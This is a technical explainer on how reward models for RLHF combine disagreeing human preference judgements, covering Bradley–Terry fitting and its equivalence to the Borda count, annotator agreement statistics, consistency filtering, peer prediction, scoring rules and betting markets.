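# Combining human preference judgements for reward models: ranking rules, peer prediction and betting markets

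## From individual judgements to a reward model

A reward model gives each answer that a language model might write a score, which should predict how much people will prefer that answer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the feedback comes from annotators, often paid contractors, who compare two or more answers to the same prompt and record which is best. Annotators frequently disagree, partly because their tastes differ and partly because some are careless. Occasionally, an annotator may also have something to gain by lying. The developer still needs one score per answer. Any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one ranking, score or label is an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

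### From prompt to trained model

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its text-predicting model GPT-3, is an early and well-documented case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts. About forty contractors took part in all.

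A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each prompt yields far more data than a single choice between two answers. But the comparisons within one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset as separate observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together in one training step prevented this.

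Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from his course on RLHF, gives the usual reason for asking for comparisons, which is that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Some interfaces also record how much better, on a five- or eight-point scale. Almost everyone then reduces the result to pairs with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label.

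From these pairs the developer fits the reward model, which is usually itself a language model that outputs one number instead of the next word. Then comes the last stage. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage and no human labels, so the reward model stood in for the annotators entirely. A penalty stops the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as

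$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the new model's distribution over answers and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the old one's. The KL term measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. If training reaches the exact optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$.

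### The Bradley–Terry model

Annotators supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, starts from the version in which every item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first item's strength then gives

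$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where}\quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 100 to every answer's score would change no prediction.

Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters $\theta$ so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For a dataset $D$ in which annotators preferred $y^{+}$ to $y^{-}$ on prompt $x$, the developer maximises the log-likelihood

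$$\sum_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\in D} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{+}) - r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big)$$

If two answers have scores 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that 73% of choices will go to the first answer. An annotator who chooses it adds log 0.73, or −0.31, to the sum, and one who chooses the other adds log 0.27, or −1.31. If ten annotators judge this pair and seven pick the first answer, the total is −6.13. Shrinking the difference from 1 to 0.85 raises the total to −6.11, the highest possible, because $\sigma(0.85)$ is 0.70. When nothing else constrains the scores of a single pair, the fit matches the predicted share to the observed share.

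A 7–3 split therefore produces a modest gap in reward, but the final stage can greatly amplify its effect. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, the optimum formula gives odds of 7 to 3 between them with $\beta = 1$, but about 69 to 1 with $\beta = 5$. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that strong optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor in the newly trained reward model.

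The 7–3 split is also ambiguous. It could come from ten people who each lean 70% towards the first answer, or from seven who firmly prefer it and three who firmly prefer the other. The formula treats these two groups alike. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard reading, in which annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a common truth. Lambert accepts this and calls the model a useful approximation. Its usefulness depends on how much annotators disagree and why.

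Figures for how much annotators disagree are fairly consistent. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Full agreement becomes rare when more people judge each item. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

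Some of this comes from individuals judging inconsistently. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one answer drawing on stored facts about them and the other not. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%, even though they were the only authority on the question. The rate was 74% where the first verdict had been "much better" and 59% where it had been "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. Seventy-five comparisons is a small sample, and the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

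### Five annotators and three answers

A small example is enough to show why the choice of rule matters. Someone asks a language model what to do about a cough that will not go away. Answer A is a careful page of advice, answer B is two blunt sentences, and answer C is A with padding. Five annotators rank them:

- two annotators put A first, then C, then B;
- three annotators put B first, then A, then C.

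Each ranking makes sense on its own, and none results from confusion or carelessness. Comparing the answers two at a time gives the following results.

| Contest | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 5 | 0 |

B wins both of its contests, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. There isn't always a Condorcet winner. If three annotators hold the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each annotator is consistent.

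In the five-person case, B is the majority favourite, but two of the five people rank it last, while nobody ranks A last. Under some reasonable rules a reward model should score B higher, and under others it should score A higher. This is an old finding about elections, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that it is not hard to find examples in which different methods pick different winners from the same inputs.

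### Accuracy and manipulability

Two tests apply to every method of combining judgements. The first is accuracy, measured against a standard that depends on the question. Some questions, such as sums or checkable facts, have a known answer. For others, the closest substitute is a panel of experts. Most questions of taste have neither, so the developer leaves some judgements out of the fitting and then checks whether the result predicts these held-out judgements.

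Reward models are usually tested on held-out judgements, and the results need careful interpretation. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for annotators whose judgements were used in training. The annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurate any model could be. The rough ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs of answers. If every pair divided opinion in the same proportion, the split would be about 84 to 16, and a model that always predicted the majority view would match 84% of individual judgements. If annotators were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the ceiling would be about 73%. The score of 69.6% might therefore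 be close to the best possible or about fourteen points below it.

The selection of test cases matters too. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of participants it had not trained on, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly. But this test covered only the 291 pairs with a strong preference, because the mild preferences had proved unstable, so the result is not directly comparable to the InstructGPT figure. A method can also do well on any held-out set while reproducing a mistake that all the annotators share.

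The second test is manipulability, meaning how far a few people can move the result and how much effort or money that takes. Among the five annotators above, one member of the group of three could turn a 3–2 majority for B over A into a 3–2 majority for A by swapping the two. If forty contractors each supplied an equal share of the data, one person would control only 2.5% of it, but might still decide the result on the prompts that person judges.

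A manipulator may have to put in effort, lose pay, risk dismissal or, in a betting market, lose money on bad bets. Routine quality control deters laziness more than lying. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 main judgements for reasons such as failed attention checks and abnormal behaviour, but somebody who reads every answer closely and then reports the opposite of what they think would pass an attention check. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists strategic annotation and fatigue among the reasons a recorded choice may differ from a real preference.

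### When honesty pays

Three ideas from economics and statistics describe whether people have a reason to report honestly.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do. A majority vote between two answers is strategyproof, because voting for the answer you like less can only help it win. A rule can be strategyproof and still be bad. Shah, in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, gives two examples that hardly anyone would want: always adopt one particular voter's favourite, or always pick the same option regardless of the votes.

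An equilibrium is a weaker notion. It means that no one gains by changing their own behaviour if everyone else's stays the same. Suppose a developer pays annotators a bonus for agreeing with a colleague. If everybody reads the answers and reports honestly, honesty may well give each person the best chance of the bonus, and that is a truthful equilibrium. But if everybody ticks the first answer without reading, a lone reader who ticks the second loses the bonus, so not reading is also an equilibrium, though an uninformative one. The existence of a truthful equilibrium therefore shows only that people can have reason to stay honest once they expect honesty from each other.

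The third idea, a proper scoring rule, is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports their true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Suppose an annotator believes there is a 70% chance that an expert panel will prefer answer A. The developer pays one dollar minus the squared error of the forecast, where the outcome counts as 1 if the panel prefers A and 0 if it does not. Reporting 0.7 earns 91 cents if A wins and 51 cents if it loses, an average of 79 cents if the annotator's belief is right. Under the same belief, reporting 0.9 averages 75 cents and reporting 1 averages 70 cents. In general, a report that is too high or too low by $d$ lowers the expected payment by $d^2$ dollars.

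The squaring makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy. If a developer instead paid, in dollars, the probability that the forecaster had put on the actual outcome, the payment would reward overconfidence. A forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would expect to earn 58 cents by reporting 0.7 and 70 cents by claiming certainty.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how meteorologists, economists and psychologists took up such rules in the 1970s. The rules are hard to use for preference data because, as the example shows, somebody has to find out what the panel thinks, and most pairs of answers have no panel.

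### Three families of method

The oldest approach is voting, in which everyone submits a choice or a ranking and a fixed rule turns the submissions into a winner or a set of scores. One such rule, the Borda count, scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. Under idealised conditions, it orders answers exactly as a fitted Bradley–Terry reward model does. Voting rules are easy to run and require nothing unusual from annotators, but they treat every submission as honest. When critics pointed this out in the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda replied that his scheme was "intended only for honest men", in the version on Shah's slides.

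Peer prediction is meant to give annotators a reason to be honest when nobody can check their judgements. The developer pays each annotator by a formula that compares their report with other people's. The crudest version is a bonus for agreement, and much of the theory consists of attempts to eliminate its uninformative equilibria. The formula changes what annotators have reason to submit but doesn't combine their reports, so the developer still needs a rule for turning them into rewards.

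Betting markets collect and combine judgements in one step. Participants trade contracts that pay out if, say, a later panel prefers A to B, and the market price serves as the group's estimate of how likely that is. People who feel sure can stake more, so confident participants have more influence on the price, as do wealthy ones. A market also needs a resolution, the event or judgement that decides which bets to pay. As with a proper scoring rule, this is difficult for questions of taste, because somebody has to say in advance what will count as the answer.

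## Deciding what the judgements are meant to measure

Before choosing a rule, a developer has to decide what the combined judgement should match. Annotators may disagree because some are mistaken, because they want different things, or because they had no opinion until someone asked. The votes can look the same in all three cases, but a method that suits one may be useless in another.

### Right answers, tastes and unsettled views

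Suppose a user asks whether the rules of geocaching allow people to bury a cache, and two model answers disagree. One is right, but annotators sometimes pick the wrong one. Accurate aggregation in this case means finding the right answer more often than a single annotator would. If five annotators each choose correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is correct 84% of the time. Adding annotators doesn't correct a misconception they all share. Voting, peer prediction and betting can each work on such a question. Peer prediction needs reports that bear on the same fact, as these do, and annotators who form their judgements in similar ways. Betting can work because an expert can later check the answer and settle the bets.

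When a judgement is a matter of taste, accurate aggregation means estimating the share of a named population that prefers each answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, where one model answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Some readers want the considerations laid out and others want a quick answer. If 60% of users prefer the short one, asking a thousand annotators will not push that figure towards 100%. Small groups estimate the share poorly, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points for ten annotators and still about 5 for a hundred.

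When raters split 60–40 on a question of taste, choosing between them means deciding whose wishes count, which is the problem voting rules address. A simple bonus for agreement works badly, because an honest rater in the 40% would earn more by reporting the majority's taste. A betting market can forecast how a named panel will split, but somebody still has to decide whether the panel's majority should prevail.

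In the third situation, one annotator scored the same exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences", argue that such responses may not express a preference at all. If so, an aggregation rule has no preference to measure. Averaging many such scores would still produce a stable number, but that number might depend mainly on the wording or layout of the question. A vote would produce a winner, peer prediction could reward annotators for settling on a convenient cue such as length, and a market would forecast the panel's reaction to the wording.

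### Testing whether a view is settled

Survey researchers faced this problem long before reward models existed. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 study, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random replies. They call a reply with no opinion behind it a non-attitude, and distinguish it from a genuine preference, a preference constructed on the spot, and an artefact of a confusing task.

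Their proposed checks all look for consistency. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare replies to several items about the same value. They tried the first two checks on existing datasets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people scored answers from chatbots. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and many of the prompts were deliberately borderline.

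Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored an identical answer twice, at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but wavering view. In a typical case of constructed preference, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind.

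The researchers assigned these labels from their own reading of the content. They labelled a case a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine a stable preference about it, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like received that label.

How often this happens is less clear. For PRISM, the main text reports inconsistency in 19.9% of 683 similar pairs, but a robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. For PluriHarms, the figure is 35.7% of 673 pairs of ratings, but 392 of the 673 pairs involve prompts that the researchers thought deserved different scores.

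The three pairs of PluriHarms prompts considered equivalent give a cleaner test. Within these pairs, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Even this might be a sincere misreading, since the second request mentions maximising power output, which could sound harmless to someone with no engineering background.

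### Does filtering remove noise or people?

According to the position paper's abstract, filtering highly inconsistent annotators out of PluriHarms flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale, but the paper's appendix supports a weaker claim.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. They then split the annotators at the median of this ratio, repeatedly drew five people per prompt, and recorded whether a majority rated the harm above 50.

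Compared with draws from everyone, draws from only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and draws from only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). These add up to 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from, though the paper doesn't say so. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' mean ratings. With halves of equal size, removing one would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The paper also doesn't report how many labels change when a random half of the annotators is removed, which would be a useful comparison.

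A change on one prompt in nine would still matter for a safety dataset, but it may not be an improvement, because the ratio does not test whether people repeat their answers. An annotator who rates a question about the risks of self-harm at 10 and a request for methods at 90 has a higher variance within the theme than one who gives about 80 to everything that mentions self-harm, yet the second annotator may be the one paying less attention. The less consistent half was also markedly more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and mean harm rating. Filtering by this ratio therefore removes many lenient opinions along with any noise.

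Li and colleagues give some reason to keep those opinions. In their data, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. These effects were small, and annotators' traits alone explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so their filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group, though it could still exclude a point of view. They leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

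A more defensible filter would use exact repeats and check whether the people it flags lean a particular way on the items they answer the same way both times. If they do, dropping them discards opinion as well as noise. Repeats are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which five annotators make 2,000 judgements each at 50 cents, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20, the standard error of someone's consistency rate is around 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch random clicking but not to rank annotators finely. Repeats also don't reveal when one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

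### How much annotators agree

Recent datasets without heavy filtering show moderate agreement. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, where coin-flipping would give 25%. The study also reports Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With two equally likely choices,

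$$\kappa = \frac{0.714 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.43$$

Experts agreed more in law and regulation (kappa 0.50), where they could check the content, than in the arts (kappa 0.35), but agreement was far from perfect in both.

Other reported figures are both higher and lower. *TaP* (2025) reports human agreement close to 80% on a sample of 300 prompts. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new annotators matched an older dataset's labels 59% of the time, compared with the 63% agreement Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

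Much higher agreement figures usually come from filtered data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.89 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three closest scores and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2. Suppose five people give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The procedure discards the two scores that favour the second answer and records a clear preference for the first. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after steps that included the same selection.

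*Omni-Reward* (2025) reports 0.701 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, after removing 15% of samples for lack of consensus. Its annotators also had a written criterion for every item, which probably accounts for some of the agreement. Removing samples that annotators disagree on is reasonable when a question has a right answer, but on a question of taste it throws away part of what the developer wanted to measure.

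Zhang and colleagues recovered the individual judgements behind two datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these pairs, they linked 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 to length, and 14% and 24% to errors in the answers. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences. However, they inferred these preferences from the content of the answers, and finding a sensible reason for each side does not show that annotators would make the same choices again.

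*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a repeat test in which people chose the same side 68% of the time. If annotators have fixed preferences and that rate comes from independent random errors, two people with identical tastes will also agree only 68% of the time. An agreement rate of 71% between people could then reflect almost no difference in taste. The two figures come from tasks too different to compare directly, but agreement between people is hard to interpret without a repeat rate from the same dataset. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the causes of annotator disagreement and similarly separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

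### What to ask annotators for

The format of the question limits what any later rule can recover from the judgements. The main options for four candidate answers are compared below. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no reply when both replies are equally likely. Each comparison count is the maximum an efficient annotator would need.

| Format | Answers to read | Comparisons | Maximum information | Pairs ordered |
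|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
| One pair on a six-point strength scale | 2 | 1, plus a strength | 2.6 bits | 1 |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 | 2 bits | 3 |
| Top two of four, in order | 4 | 4 | 3.6 bits | 5 |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 5 | 4.6 bits | 6 |

A full ranking of four answers is efficient because the annotator orders six pairs by reading four answers, while judging each pair separately would mean reading twelve. It also supplies every comparison Borda scoring uses. However, it makes the annotator order answers they may barely be able to tell apart. Asking only for the first and second choices avoids some of this and loses only the order of the bottom two.

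The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) uses the best-of-four format. At least ten people judged each of its 2,582 prompts, so the data shows where they disagreed. The paper also shows that the choice of candidates can matter a great deal. When models produced the candidates independently, the answers were so alike that training on choices between them barely moved a model towards any of four sets of values. Fine-tuned models beat the original in roughly 70–90% of comparisons when one model deliberately wrote four contrasting answers instead. An AI judge made the choices and scored the results in this experiment, so it shows what a model could learn from the data but not how people would choose.

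Recording the strength of each preference takes little effort and helps to identify weak evidence. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports repeat rates of 74% for strong choices and 59% for weak ones. If we again assume that slips are independent, a strong choice matches the person's real preference about 85% of the time and a weak one about 71%. A strong choice then carries roughly 0.38 bits and a weak one 0.13, so one strong choice provides about as much information as three weak ones. These estimates are rough and assume that a real preference exists.

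People also use strength scales differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the scores from one vendor's annotators clustered around "better" in both directions, while those from another clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors' training or the difficulty of the prompts could explain this. When people haven't settled on a view, an "unsure" option is more useful than a finer scale. The eight-point scale that Lambert describes from early work on Claude has no option for a tie, so annotators have to choose one response.

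### Choosing admissible methods

Many comparisons involve both fact and taste, as when one answer is more accurate and the other is more pleasant to read. Asking about accuracy and style separately lets the developer handle each differently. Having the same person repeat a comparison can help reveal unsettled views, although people also waver on hard factual questions. An outside check, where one exists, can distinguish a common mistake from a shared taste.

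| Kind of question | What the result should match | Admissible methods |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, imperfectly seen | The answer a reliable check would give | Majority vote; peer prediction among similar annotators; a betting market if someone will check |
| Real difference of taste | The spread of preferences in a named population | A voting rule chosen for how it treats minorities; forecasts or bets on how a named panel will split |
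| No settled view | Nothing yet | None until the developer rewrites the question, adds criteria or drops the item |

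## Borda count and what standard reward-model fitting does

When annotators disagree about a matter of taste, the developer needs a voting rule. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model amounts to choosing Borda count, because with enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda counts. For the five annotators who judged answers about a cough, Borda count ranks A first, although three of them prefer B.

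### Counting wins

Under the Borda count, a voter who ranks $m$ options gives $m-1$ points to the first, $m-2$ to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. With three options, the points are 2, 1 and 0.

| Answer | From two annotators (A > C > B) | From three annotators (B > A > C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 7 |
| B | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 |

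Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so counting head-to-head wins gives the same totals. A beats B twice and C five times, so its total is 7.

So Borda also works without full rankings. If different people judge different pairs, the developer can average each answer's win rates against the other answers, counting a tie as half a win. A wins 40% of the time against B and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B averages 60% and C 20%.

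If answer A loses narrowly to B but beats C unanimously, Borda gives A full credit for the size of its win over C. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. The classic complaint is that it helps bland answers beat distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### Fitting Bradley–Terry to the same votes

Suppose the five annotators each judge all three pairs, which makes 15 comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so we can fix C's score at 0 and look for A's score $a$ and B's score $b$. The log-likelihood is

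$$2\log\sigma(a-b) + 3\log\sigma(b-a) + 5\log\sigma(a) + 3\log\sigma(b) + 2\log\sigma(-b)$$

and it peaks at $a \approx 1.55$ and $b \approx 1.24$. The reward model prefers A.

| Contest | Votes for the first, out of 5 | Votes the fitted model expects |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 2.88 |
| A against C | 5 | 4.12 |
| B against C | 3 | 3.88 |

The model predicts that 58% of people prefer A to B, when only 40% do. It gives each answer a single score, and no set of scores can match all three results. If B scores a little higher than A, and A scores so far above C that everyone prefers it, then B should beat C almost every time, but B wins only 60% of those votes. With the best-fitting scores, the prediction for each pair is off by 0.88 of a vote. Each answer is in two pairs, and its predicted votes are too high in one and too low by the same amount in the other, so the expected totals still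 match the actual ones, with 7 wins for A, 6 for B and 2 for C.

A scores 0.31 higher than B. Training a language model on these scores with $\beta = 5$ would multiply the odds of A over B by 4.6 at the theoretical optimum.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this case on a language model, with the colours red, blue and green in place of A, B and C. They simulated a population with the same split of rankings, drew 2,048 comparisons from it, and used copies of Google's small Gemma 2 model for both the reward model and the model being trained. When asked for its favourite colour, the trained model chose red with probability close to 1, although 60% of the simulated population ranked blue first. The test used one prompt and one-word answers, so it confirms that the predicted result occurs in actual training but not that it is common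 in ordinary preference data.

### Why the two orders agree

Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times answer $i$ beat answer $j$, and let $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ be the number of times annotators compared them. Raising $r_i$ slightly increases $\log\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ at the rate $1 - \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ and decreases $\log\sigma(r_j - r_i)$ at the rate $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Adding these effects over all of $i$'s comparisons gives the slope of the log-likelihood $L$:

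$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j \ne i}\Big[w_{ij}\big(1-\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big) - w_{ji}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\Big] = \sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij} - \sum_{j\ne i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

At the maximum the slope is zero, so

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij}}_{\text{observed wins}} = \underbrace{\sum_{j\ne i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)}_{\text{expected wins}}$$

This holds however many times annotators compared each pair. Now suppose they compared every pair the same number of times, $n$. Write $W_i$ for answer $i$'s observed wins, divide both sides by $n$, and add a half to each, as if every answer had also tied with itself:

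$$\frac{W_i}{n} + \frac{1}{2} = \sum_{\text{all } j}\sigma(r_i - r_j) = f(r_i), \qquad \text{where}\quad f(t)=\sum_{\text{all } j}\sigma(t-r_j)$$

The function $f$ is the same for every answer and always rises with $t$, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins. Since the wins are the Borda totals, the scores and the Borda counts rank the answers in the same order, although the gaps between scores need not be proportional to the gaps between Borda counts.

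Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of observed and expected wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results, and others have since rediscovered it independently several times. The equality requires a best set of scores to exist. If all five annotators had put A first, no such set would exist, because the fit would keep improving as A's score rose towards infinity. A small penalty on large scores prevents this and leaves the order unchanged.

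The argument also relies on the logistic curve, because with a different S-shaped curve the best fit generally no longer makes expected wins equal observed wins. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model that estimates the curve from the data and allows flat stretches. Two answers can then have different scores but the same predicted win rates, so the paper recommends ranking answers by their predicted Borda counts instead of their scores.

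### The hidden-context theorem

The fit does not record which annotator cast which vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following and momentary errors of judgement.

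Let $z$ stand for the hidden context and $u(a,z)$ for the utility of answer $a$ in that context, meaning how good the answer is for the person judging. For a randomly drawn context, $p(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ has higher utility than $b$, with ties counted as half. The Borda count of $a$ is then its average probability of winning over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of candidate answers:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

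The theorem is that Bradley–Terry fitting gives $a$ a higher score than $b$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$. The proof is essentially the derivation above, with probabilities in place of vote counts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model expressive enough to give every answer whatever score fits best. They also assume the same distribution of contexts for every pair, so the theorem doesn't cover a dataset in which doctors judge one pair and teenagers another.

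Real reward models fall well short of these conditions. If a single annotator sees each prompt, there are no votes on that prompt to count, and judgements are combined only because the reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Sharing parameters lets it score answers nobody has judged, but can also break guarantees that Borda provides. All five annotators prefer A to C, for instance, so Borda must rank A higher. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse even a unanimous preference. In an extreme case, where a reward model can detect only length and longer answers win most comparisons in its data, it will score C above A because C is A with padding.

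Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, showed that a version of the Borda count and Bradley–Terry fitting both converge on an optimal ranking under a "low-noise" condition. This condition is strictly weaker than assuming the Bradley–Terry model is true, and they were surprised that it was enough for Bradley–Terry fitting. But it still excludes some cases. If "optimal" means agreeing with the majorities, neither method would find the optimal ranking in the running example, because more votes in the same proportions would never move either one to B.

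Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position, Borda is the only one, up to rescaling, whose ranking depends solely on the share of votes in each pair. Counting only first places, for example, requires more information. Suppose two annotators rank three options B > A > C and C > A > B, and another two rank them A > B > C and C > B > A. Every pair splits one vote to one in both groups, but A has no first places in the first group and one in the second. Rules based on majority contests, such as Copeland, can also use the pairwise shares.

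### When Borda matches average utility

Borda count sometimes finds the answer with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that its ranking matches the ranking by average utility when each answer's utility equals its average plus random variation that is independent and identically distributed across answers, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition would hold if annotators shared the same tastes but misjudged every answer by similar random amounts. The guarantee doesn't apply when some answers divide people more than others.

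Their motivating example is a chatbot that helps students with university admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth 10 to the other 20%. The average is

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 1.2$$

so mentioning the grant is better on average than leaving it out, which is worth 0. But 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it, and the fitted reward model scores it 1.39 lower. Raising the benefit to poorer students from 10 to 1,000 would not change a single vote.

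It would be natural to conclude that Borda goes wrong only when the majority does. In another of their examples, though, the majority agrees with average utility on every pair and Borda still disagrees. With 100 annotators and the answers named X, Y and Z, it works like this:

| Answer | Utility to 60 people | To 30 people | To 10 people | Average | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 120 |
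| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 130 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

X has the highest average and beats both other answers by 60 votes to 40. Y wins the Borda count because it beats Z by 90 to 10.

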